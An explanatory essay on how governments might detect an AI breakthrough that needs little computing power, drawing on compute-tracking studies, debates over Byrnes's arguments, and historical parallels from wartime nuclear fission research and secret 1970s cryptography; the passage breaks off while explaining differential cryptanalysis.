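# How governments would learn of an AI breakthrough that needs little computing power

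## What a compute-cheap breakthrough is and what signs it would leave

Governments follow the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through things that are hard to hide: shipments of specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the electricity they use and the money companies spend on them. This works because, since the 1950s and more evidently since 2010, AI breakthroughs have come more often from simple methods given more computing power than from human knowledge built in by hand. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) attributes this observation to the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. A discovery that made very capable AI possible with little computing power would remove most of the physical evidence. The closest precedents for how a state would then find out come from nuclear physics, cryptography and germ warfare.

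### Compute, and the range of training runs

Compute is the processing work used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as additions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress at the frontier. It estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5× a year. One estimate in the report is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year.

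A compute-cheap breakthrough would be a much bigger event than that yearly drift. It is a new idea that yields a large jump in AI capability on hardware that a small company or university group could afford. It also differs from catching up, which means matching an existing capability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to catch up fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. A small group that copies last year's best model at a fraction of the price may well alarm officials, but they already know what such a model can do. A capability that no government has seen before is harder to detect.

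Some advances in AI have needed little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems inside chatbots). Together they used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics chips. Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a newer example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, after three hours on eight H100s, a common data-centre chip. This costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run.

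An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the nanochat run cannot have used more than 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the same rental price, a start-up could afford 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $85,000 if the chips never idled and perhaps two or three times that in practice. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, listed the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known.

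| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware or cost |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the Transformer paper, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | One machine with eight graphics chips |
| nanochat, 2026 (GPT-2 level) | Under 9 × 10¹⁹ | Eight H100s for three hours, $73 |
| Upper range for a small company | About 10²³ | $85,000 to $250,000 in rented chips |
| GPT-4, mostly 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Large data centre |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest known run by mid-2026 |

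A factor of about 5,000 separates the small company's budget from the largest known run.

### Which signs would vanish

Even private researchers can detect large amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes public trackers of who buys, owns and uses AI chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's Ben Cottier estimated from outside that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Governments can also use satellites and customs records.

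Power use and chip purchases would not reveal a group with ten H100s. Ten such chips draw around ten kilowatts with their cooling, about as much as a few electric ovens, and their owner could have bought them for many ordinary purposes. Rented chips would be even harder to spot, because a small run would be lost among all the other uses of AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the best-resourced developers together for probably under half. Even small runs whose results are made public often go uncounted. Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections.

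A common shortcut is to estimate a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests, as Epoch AI did when Chinese developers disclosed too little about their models. If a model scored well but was trained with little compute, this method would greatly overestimate that compute, and officials might spend months looking for a large data centre that does not exist.

### Which signs would remain

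The remaining signs would come mostly from the people involved. Researchers talk to colleagues, apply for money, change jobs and sometimes abruptly stop publishing. They also write messages, draft papers and code. If they use their discovery, they may produce unusual outputs, such as solutions to problems that no known system can solve, or have sudden income without an obvious source. Heavy use could also leave some physical evidence, since a discoverer who wants to run thousands of copies of the system has to rent chips.

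These signs are weaker evidence than a data centre because nearly all of them have innocent explanations. A researcher may stop publishing after having a child or joining a hedge fund. Income and rented chips would also appear only if the discoverer chose to sell something, and a project that costs little needs early customers less.

### Would a breakthrough be cheap?

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that a breakthrough of this kind is coming. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks LLMs will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, but that some algorithm can, because humans can. Byrnes sees the human cortex as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome. That same design, unchanged, produced farming,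 science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

The compute figure comes from a separate argument about how much processing a brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts with an existing report's estimate of the brain's computation and lowers it. He also estimates that the brain's learned information is no more than about 100 billion bits, far fewer than its 100 trillion synapses. He concludes that one retail gaming graphics card would probably run a human-level AI at human speed. *Foom & Doom 1* adds a guess that training such an AI from scratch would take a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. Using GPT-4 as the reference, that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Byrnes expects researchers to use roughly ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or about 10²² FLOP, so the two guesses are consistent.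 The training would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Byrnes's timeline matters as much to a government trying to keep watch as the amount of computing power needed. Byrnes expects the new approach to go from looking irrelevant to far surpassing people with 0 to 30 person-years of work, in at most about two years. Until shortly before it surpassed people, it would be a niche subject with a few enthusiasts. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it. Knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would then help "only marginally".

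Such a breakthrough could be possible even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but points to ideas that came late for no obvious reason, such as wheels on suitcases. Another example is the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others set out a simple framework. Byrnes also doubts that LLMs will find the new paradigm before people do, expecting them to remain research aids on a par with search engines. If Byrnes is wrong about that, the discoverer could be a large AI company, which governments already watch, or anybody with a subscription to an LLM.

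In a reply beneath the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts much less of the story, arguing that a weaker and less efficient version of any new paradigm will come first, and that people will run it on very large machines because it will first become useful there. Greenblatt expects someone to have automated large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Based on the game-playing program AlphaZero, Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If this view is right, a government would get physical evidence before the low-compute version arrived.

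A reply from June 2026, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, disputes the idea that because people learn from so little data, there must be a far better algorithm to discover. People come to a new task with priors from evolution and years of childhood. In one experiment it describes, researchers masked the familiar visual cues in a simple video game, and the time players needed rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. The post concludes that most ways of closing the gap would take more compute than frontier systems use now. Byrnes answered in the comments that the low estimate rests mainly on how much computing the brain does, and less on data efficiency. The objection therefore doesn't overturn the estimate, but no experiment has yet tested the calculation behind it.

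Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, points out that even under a new paradigm, human-level AI would very likely still use neural networks, and probably deep learning, and so would build mostly on the same research as today's chatbots. Some of the people pursuing alternatives are also well known and well funded. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, profiles several, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. If one of those ventures made the discovery, governments would at least already know that the venture existed.

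### What the record of LLMs suggests

The best evidence against breakthroughs that need little compute comes from studies of past improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked how much compute each innovation saves and whether the saving depends on the size of the run. They define the gain f(C) so that a new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the innovation saves a university the same proportion of compute as it saves OpenAI, but if f grows with C, most of the benefit goes to the developers with the most compute.

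The researchers first took a small Transformer and swapped out one component at a time, measuring the compute it needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design for handling text, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at an easy performance target and 29× at a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute used: the Transformer itself (352×) and Chinchilla scaling (3.7×), a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. For small runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only 20×, less than the 32× gain expected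 from ordinary chip improvement over ten years.

If future ideas behave the same way, a small group cannot get the large jump on small hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case. In the usual model, capability is the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T, so a leap in A raises capability at any scale. In the extreme model, capability rises with A only as long as T is greater than A, so a group with a brilliant algorithm but little hardware would need more compute to get the algorithm's full benefit.

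The extrapolation deserves some suspicion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude beyond that. The experiments also left out data and everything after the first stage of training. Data seems to matter a great deal. In small experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found larger gains from better data than from better model designs. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 reply, argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated their case. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of a model at a time, as a flat 2× gain, but later studies put the gain at 7× to 20× and found that it grows with scale.

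Barnett estimated the compute behind 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The estimates cover the compute used to find each idea, not the compute needed to benefit from it. A quarter of the innovations needed almost none. If a regulator had capped every researcher at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, about half of the 36 would still have been possible. Among the innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the requirement is growing 2.53× a year. The estimates leave out failed experiments and anything that companies kept secret, so the true figures are higher. Barnett adds that a shortage of compute might push researchers towards ideas that suit small machines, in which case the past record would understate what they could find.

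These studies describe ideas that often took little computing power to find but a lot to exploit. Inventing the Transformer took eight chips, but turning it into GPT-4 took a worldwide building programme. Anyone tracking only hardware would have missed the invention until that building programme began.

Smaller hidden advantages seem to be common already. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mostly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of 7.5. Yet developers differed by up to 61× in the compute they needed for the same capability, partly because of methods they kept to themselves. Technical progress had its largest effects on smaller models, below the frontier.

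Nothing in the history of LLMs resembles the full version, a large jump on ten chips. That is some evidence against it, but the evidence is weakened because Byrnes is talking about a different kind of system. He accepts most of Gundlach and colleagues' findings and reads them as mild support for his view. If a field quickly gets close to the limit of a new method, a new paradigm could also go quickly from obscure to powerful. A breakthrough worth a factor of ten or a hundred, found by a few people and then run on large machines, looks considerably more likely than Byrnes's scenario. A government would still want to hear about such a breakthrough when it is found, before it is run on large machines.

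### Four steps from a sign to a belief

Four things have to happen before a government has learned of a discovery:

1. A sign exists. Somebody has written a message, posted some code or told a friend.
2. Somebody collects it. Collection is the work of intelligence services, which gather information from people, intercepted communications, computer intrusion and open sources.
3. An analyst recognises what it means.
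4. The people who decide believe the analyst.

A government fully recognizes a breakthrough only when an analyst understands it and decision-makers believe it. The detection delay is the time from the discovery to that recognition.

With a large data centre, the main difficulty is collecting the evidence, and a good photograph does much to persuade a minister. With a compute-cheap breakthrough, the main difficulty is getting an analyst to recognise the evidence and a minister to believe it. Byrnes expects the decisive work to look like researchers playing with toy models and posting the results online, where anyone can collect it but almost nobody can tell which of many thousands of such posts matters. Persuading the minister may be harder still, because he or she would have to accept that a handful of people had overtaken companies that spend billions, and would naturally ask experts for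 a second opinion. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence, so most of them would probably say the analyst was wrong.

### Home and rival governments

The home government has legal authority over the discoverer, so it can demand reports, send inspectors and protect employees who come forward, but it would have trouble knowing whom to ask. Reporting duties often begin at a compute threshold, an amount of training compute set by law, and a small discoverer would be far below it. Many countries also forbid their intelligence services to spy on residents without some ground for suspicion, which an obscure research group doesn't give them.

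A rival government has no such authority and must rely on open sources, spying or being told. Its intelligence services may face fewer legal limits when breaking into foreign networks, but they have to choose targets, and the obvious ones are the famous companies. Its own researchers may also make the same discovery independently and then begin to wonder who else has it. If a state agency makes the discovery first, its own government knows at once, while the rival has to get past people whose job is to keep it from finding out.

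### Why the discoverer may be slow

Both governments may also learn of a breakthrough late because its discoverer doesn't recognize it at first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefit depends on scale can look modest in a small experiment, and that some ideas might even do worse than existing methods until somebody tests them with more computing power. Poor settings can also hide a good method. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, a standard training procedure, was inherently worse for Transformers than another procedure, Adam, until a 2025 study found only a very small gap with the right settings.

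The Chinchilla correction shows this delay. In 2020 researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The rule was wrong, partly because they had tested only small models, and it wasn't corrected until 2022. Byrnes suggests that nobody caught the error sooner because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs.

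An idea that really needs little compute should become apparent sooner, since its benefits do not depend on a large cluster and its owner can repeat the experiment every week. Byrnes still expects even this kind of idea to be unimpressive until late, because a system that learns from scratch has to learn a lot before it can do anything an LLM cannot. Until then, a spy reading the group's messages would find complaints about a toy model that does not work very well.

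## Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1949: open papers, sudden silence and spies

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms break into much lighter ones when neutrons hit them. They published in January 1939, and by the end of that month physicists in New York were discussing bombs. Splitting a uranium nucleus, which physicists soon called fission, releases energy. If it also releases two or more neutrons, those can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A few people could test whether it does with a university laboratory and a strong source of radioactivity. At this stage the work was nearly as cheap and as hard to see from outside as the AI research Byrnes has in mind.

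### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the physicists' letters and cables, recounts that Szilard had earlier patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The British government therefore had a written warning years before fission was discovered, but nothing came of it because leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind.

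On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist. He raised the possibility of keeping neutron results out of print but made no request yet, as he was writing to explain a cable he might send later. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same proposal with "Nuts!", and he wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did without mentioning secrecy. Szilard had still sent no cable by mid-March, when Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

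The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later asked the journal to hold them. At the end of the month, Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but editors would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support.

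Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, thought a bomb was many years away, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. A mistaken press release had also convinced the French that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

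Weart thinks the plan very nearly succeeded, which may overstate its chances. Physicists everywhere already knew that fission existed and what to measure next. Niels Bohr, who went along with the plan, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Only two groups were then doing this experiment, though, so a pact might have kept the result secret for some months.

### The scientists who went to their governments

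The French figure alarmed people who had never heard of Szilard's plan. In Britain the physicist George Thomson warned his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and on 24 April the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth separately wrote to the War Office. The ministry had met with physicists by 29 April, a week after the paper appeared.

The American government took longer. According to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing, so the early efforts came largely from a few foreign-born colleagues. Fermi spoke to Navy officials in March 1939, and they asked him to keep them informed. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, prepared with Szilard and dated 2 August, which the economist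 Alexander Sachs delivered in person on 11 October. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee. According to the Nuclear Museum, its first report came on 1 November and recommended acquiring uranium oxide for research. After that the committee did very little. When Szilard pressed it about secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Officials had some reason to be relaxed, since physicists assumed that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb using only uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily, would need kilograms rather than tons, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). They set this out in a memorandum, and the British government appointed six physicists, known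 as the MAUD committee, to check it. In July 1941 the committee reported that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough and that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Churchill approved the project late that summer. American scientists also received the report, and Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research, briefed the president in October.

| Government | Warnings from scientists | First official steps | Decision on a bomb |
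|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Joos, Harteck and Groth, April 1939 | Meeting of physicists, 29 April 1939 | Against, 1942 |
| United States | Einstein's letter, delivered 11 October 1939 | Uranium Committee, report of 1 November 1939 | To explore it, October 1941 |
| Britain | Thomson, spring 1939; Frisch and Peierls, spring 1940 | MAUD committee, 1940 | To build it, late summer 1941 |
| Soviet Union | Letters to the Academy of Sciences, about spring 1939; letters to leaders, 1941 and 1942 | Order to resume research, 28 September 1942 | Crash programme, 20 August 1945 |

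The Frisch–Peierls memorandum is the closest thing in this history to a breakthrough that needs little computing power, because two people with pen and paper showed that an atomic bomb was a practical possibility rather than a remote one. Its mathematics came from a paper that Peierls had published openly, after wondering whether he should. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the same paper and by 1941 had independently calculated a critical mass (the minimum needed for an explosion) of ten kilograms, about a year after Frisch and Peierls.

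German physicists had access to the same published papers but never did the calculation properly. Germany's best experts learned of the largest secret weapons project of the war from the radio. In August 1945 Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, was a prisoner in an English country house when he heard the BBC's six o'clock news about Hiroshima. He supposed that some amateur had fooled the Americans, but by the nine o'clock news he and his colleagues accepted the report.

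### The journal silence of 1940

Scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but papers kept appearing in the neutral United States. Szilard first held back his own paper from February 1940, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but kept the measurement secret when a senior colleague asked him to. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting what turned out to be plutonium, the easiest material to make a bomb from.

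On 15 June the *Physical Review* nevertheless printed a letter from Berkeley describing the first step towards plutonium. Its authors hadn't seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him every fission paper before printing it. Within weeks his subcommittee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, without any government involvement.

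The censorship probably did some good. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and committed themselves to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But a specialist could notice that a busy field had suddenly gone quiet.

### Flerov's inference

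Georgy Flerov was well placed to notice the silence because American scientists had not responded to his own discovery. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had found that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. A former assistant of Igor Kurchatov, who later became scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, recalled that the lack of response helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were working on a bomb. This recollection is third-hand, from a history that the bookseller Ptak quotes on his blog.

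By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He looked through American journals, found no new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that there was a secret project. According to a review of Holloway's history in *The New York Review of Books*, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme, but it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made any difference.

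Flerov's inference was right, but his evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists had moved to other war work. An American who noticed the gap in Soviet journals and reasoned as Flerov did would have wrongly concluded that Stalin was building a bomb. Flerov had better evidence because the American papers stopped appearing in the summer of 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. Even so, he could infer from the missing papers only that a project probably existed, not its methods, size or progress. His letter also came almost two years after Breit's censorship began.

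### What the spies reported and how far Moscow believed them

By then Soviet intelligence had known for months. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's research, dates the first confirmation to September 1941, when a spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb. John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge, supplied the MAUD report itself in October, the same month that Bush briefed Roosevelt on it.

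Other reports were much less reliable. Alexander Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No. 1*, which contains extracts he copied from the KGB's file on the bomb in the 1990s, includes two examples. In November 1941 Soviet intelligence officers in New York reported that American professors were in London working on an explosive so strong that the aircraft dropping it would need time to fly more than 200 miles away. The following spring Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia, told an acquaintance who was a Soviet source that he was working on a radioactive bomb that might melt buildings for hundreds of miles around, and that the Germans were far ahead. On 5 April 1942 Moscow replied that the report was accurate about the work but exaggerated what the Americans had achieved, and sent seven technical questions, including how the Americans separated uranium-235. The officers in Moscow could sort fact from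 rumour, presumably because they had the British material to check it against.

Their superiors were harder to convince. Holloway gives two reasons why nobody acted on the MAUD report. The German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that was years away could wait. Lavrentii Beria, who controlled the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap, because the Cambridge spies' material seemed too good to be true. A KGB officer quoted in *Carnegie Quarterly* recalled that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on something with no future. According to *The Independent*, Beria once threatened to put his officers "in the cellar" if the reports proved to be disinformation.

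Soviet scientists had also been writing to officials about the implications of published research. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov told the defence commissar, citing mostly foreign papers, that a chain reaction was possible. According to Holloway, information about German work that reached Stalin by another route finally led to a decision. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order (translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive) telling the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Kurchatov, who was to lead the work, saw the MAUD report a month or two later, about a year after it had reached Moscow. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

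Soviet leaders were still only half convinced that the bomb mattered. In early 1945 their project employed perhaps a thousand people, and in May Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had supplied details of the plutonium bomb, and Beria had reports that a test would take place around 10 July. The leaders were not fully convinced until the bombing of Hiroshima. Two weeks after it, Stalin made building a bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it.

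American leaders, by contrast, feared a German bomb but had almost no information about one. In a March 1942 letter to Roosevelt, Bush admitted that he had no indication of how far the enemy had got and had taken "no definite steps toward finding out". Germany was about to drop out of the race he had in mind.

### How the United States found the Soviet test

After the war, American analysts estimated when the Soviet Union would get its own bomb. Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) describes how their estimates became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that mid-1950 was a "remotely possible" date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. The CIA repeated these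 dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

The analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the American bomb project, had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but Soviet secrecy prevented this. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field reported that no useful science of any kind was coming out of the country. Because the silence covered every field, it gave no clue to when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The analysts turned to uranium, using pre-war geological surveys to estimate how much ore the Soviet Union had.

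Better evidence was available. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. Soon the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's account. The analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but decided that the Russians didn't have enough ore to supply them.

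They also assumed that spying had brought the Soviet Union no benefit. Carnegie Quarterly reports that without stolen information the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which was within the CIA's original range. Much of the error may have come from this assumption. The 1949 test was late by the Soviet Union's own schedule, since Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947.

A system that didn't depend on anyone guessing the date detected the test. William Burr (2009), who collected the declassified records, traces it to September 1947, when General Eisenhower gave the air force the job of detecting foreign nuclear activity. By the spring of 1949, weather aircraft routinely carried filters to catch radioactive dust. On 3 September, five days after the explosion, one of them picked up traces on a flight from Japan to Alaska. It was the system's 112th alert, and natural events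 such as earthquakes had caused all the earlier ones.

More flights followed, including British ones north of Scotland, and the navy examined rainwater. On 9 September, Hillenkoetter told Truman in a memo of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. By 19 September the air force had concluded that the debris came from a plutonium bomb exploded between 27 and 30 August. A panel including Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, agreed. On 20 September a CIA office that had lost touch with the scientific work issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

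### How well the comparison with AI holds

Because fission research was published openly from the start, every major government had physicists who understood what a chain reaction could do. Flerov knew which papers to expect, and Kurchatov could tell whether a report was sound. If an AI discoverer published an early version of a new method, the few specialists who saw its importance might alert their governments within days, as Harteck and Groth did. If the discoverer published nothing, there would be no established field whose sudden silence others could notice. Software can count AI papers by author and topic far faster than Flerov could search journals, but the count would barely change if a group of five people stopped publishing.

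The need for factories made the biggest difference. Moscow could disbelieve its spies for years and still have a bomb by 1949, because the Americans had to build enormous plants and took almost four years from Roosevelt's briefing to make a bomb. A small group with ten H100s needs no such plants, and a leader as suspicious as Beria could doubt his spies for the whole of the two years that Byrnes allows.

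A training run also leaves nothing like fallout. Stalin couldn't stop the fallout from drifting across the Pacific, and the filters that caught it gave Truman physical evidence. Experts who had never seen the Soviet project could test that evidence in several laboratories. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the system's outputs, which its owner could keep private. If a breakthrough needed little computing power, a rival government would mostly have stolen documents and the word of informants, the kinds of evidence that Beria distrusted for four years.

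## Secret discoveries in cryptography since 1970

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is a better comparison than nuclear physics for a breakthrough that leaves no physical evidence. One person with a pencil can devise a new code or a new attack on an old one, and using it doesn't require a factory. In the 1970s people working in secret had two important ideas that academics rediscovered only years later. In 2026 AI systems began to produce results of the same kind, and the companies that owned the systems had to decide whom to tell.

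### How public-key encryption works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. An army with thousands of radios needed many couriers. Public-key encryption removes the need for couriers. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it.

In RSA, the best-known version, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number, e. The sender turns a message m (written as a number) into c, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The recipient recovers m by raising c to a private power d and again taking the remainder. This works if e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

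With p = 3 and q = 11, n is 33, and e = 3 goes with d = 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, because 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. To decrypt 31, the recipient computes 31⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. Anyone who can split n into p and q can work out d. This is easy for 33, but RSA's security rests on the difficulty of doing it for numbers hundreds of digits long.

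### What GCHQ found and did not use

James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1969 he was looking for a cheaper way to supply the armed forces with encryption keys. He had read an old Bell Labs report on a telephone scrambler in which the listener added noise to the line and later subtracted it, so the speaker needed no secret. Ellis wondered whether a mathematical cipher could also work without the sender knowing a secret. In January 1970 he wrote a classified report proving that it could in principle, but his method used look-up tables far too large to build.

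For more than three years nobody at GCHQ found a practical version. Then in the autumn of 1973 a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old number theorist who had just joined. Cocks worked out what was essentially RSA in about half an hour that evening. According to Simon Singh's *The Code Book* (1999), he was at home, where he was not allowed to write it down, so he had to remember it until morning. His friend Malcolm Williamson looked for a flaw but found a different method, which he described in January 1974.

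GCHQ did very little with any of this. Computers were then too slow to make the methods attractive, and nobody could prove that the methods were secure. Williamson didn't write up a simpler form of his method until August 1976, partly because he had come to doubt the whole idea. Some government mathematicians understood the discovery, but the people who could have put it to use weren't convinced that it mattered. If detection requires convincing those people, the British government had a long detection delay even though its own employees had made the discovery.

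Outsiders who found the same ideas also had trouble getting recognition. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a course project in which one person sends another many puzzles, each hiding a key and a label. The second person solves one at random and announces its label, so both know which key to use. With N puzzles, each person does about N steps of work, while an eavesdropper needs about N². Merkle's instructor did not see the point, and a journal did not publish the idea until 1978.

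Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976, almost seven years after Ellis's report. It described the general idea and also the key-exchange method that Williamson had written up three months earlier. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found RSA in 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks.

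GCHQ said nothing for another two decades. Diffie heard a rumour and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would say only that the outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. The agency released the papers in December 1997, nearly 28 years after the first was written and a few weeks after Ellis died.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The other secret was a method of attacking ciphers. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data, and banks everywhere soon used it. DES scrambles each block of data in 16 rounds, using small substitution tables and a 56-bit key.

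In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker picks pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, has such a cipher encrypt them all with the same unknown key, and records how the results differ within each pair. A perfect cipher would produce every possible difference equally often. If one difference turns up too often just before the last round, the attacker can guess part of the last round's key and use each guess to undo that round for many pairs. The right guess produces the expected difference most often.

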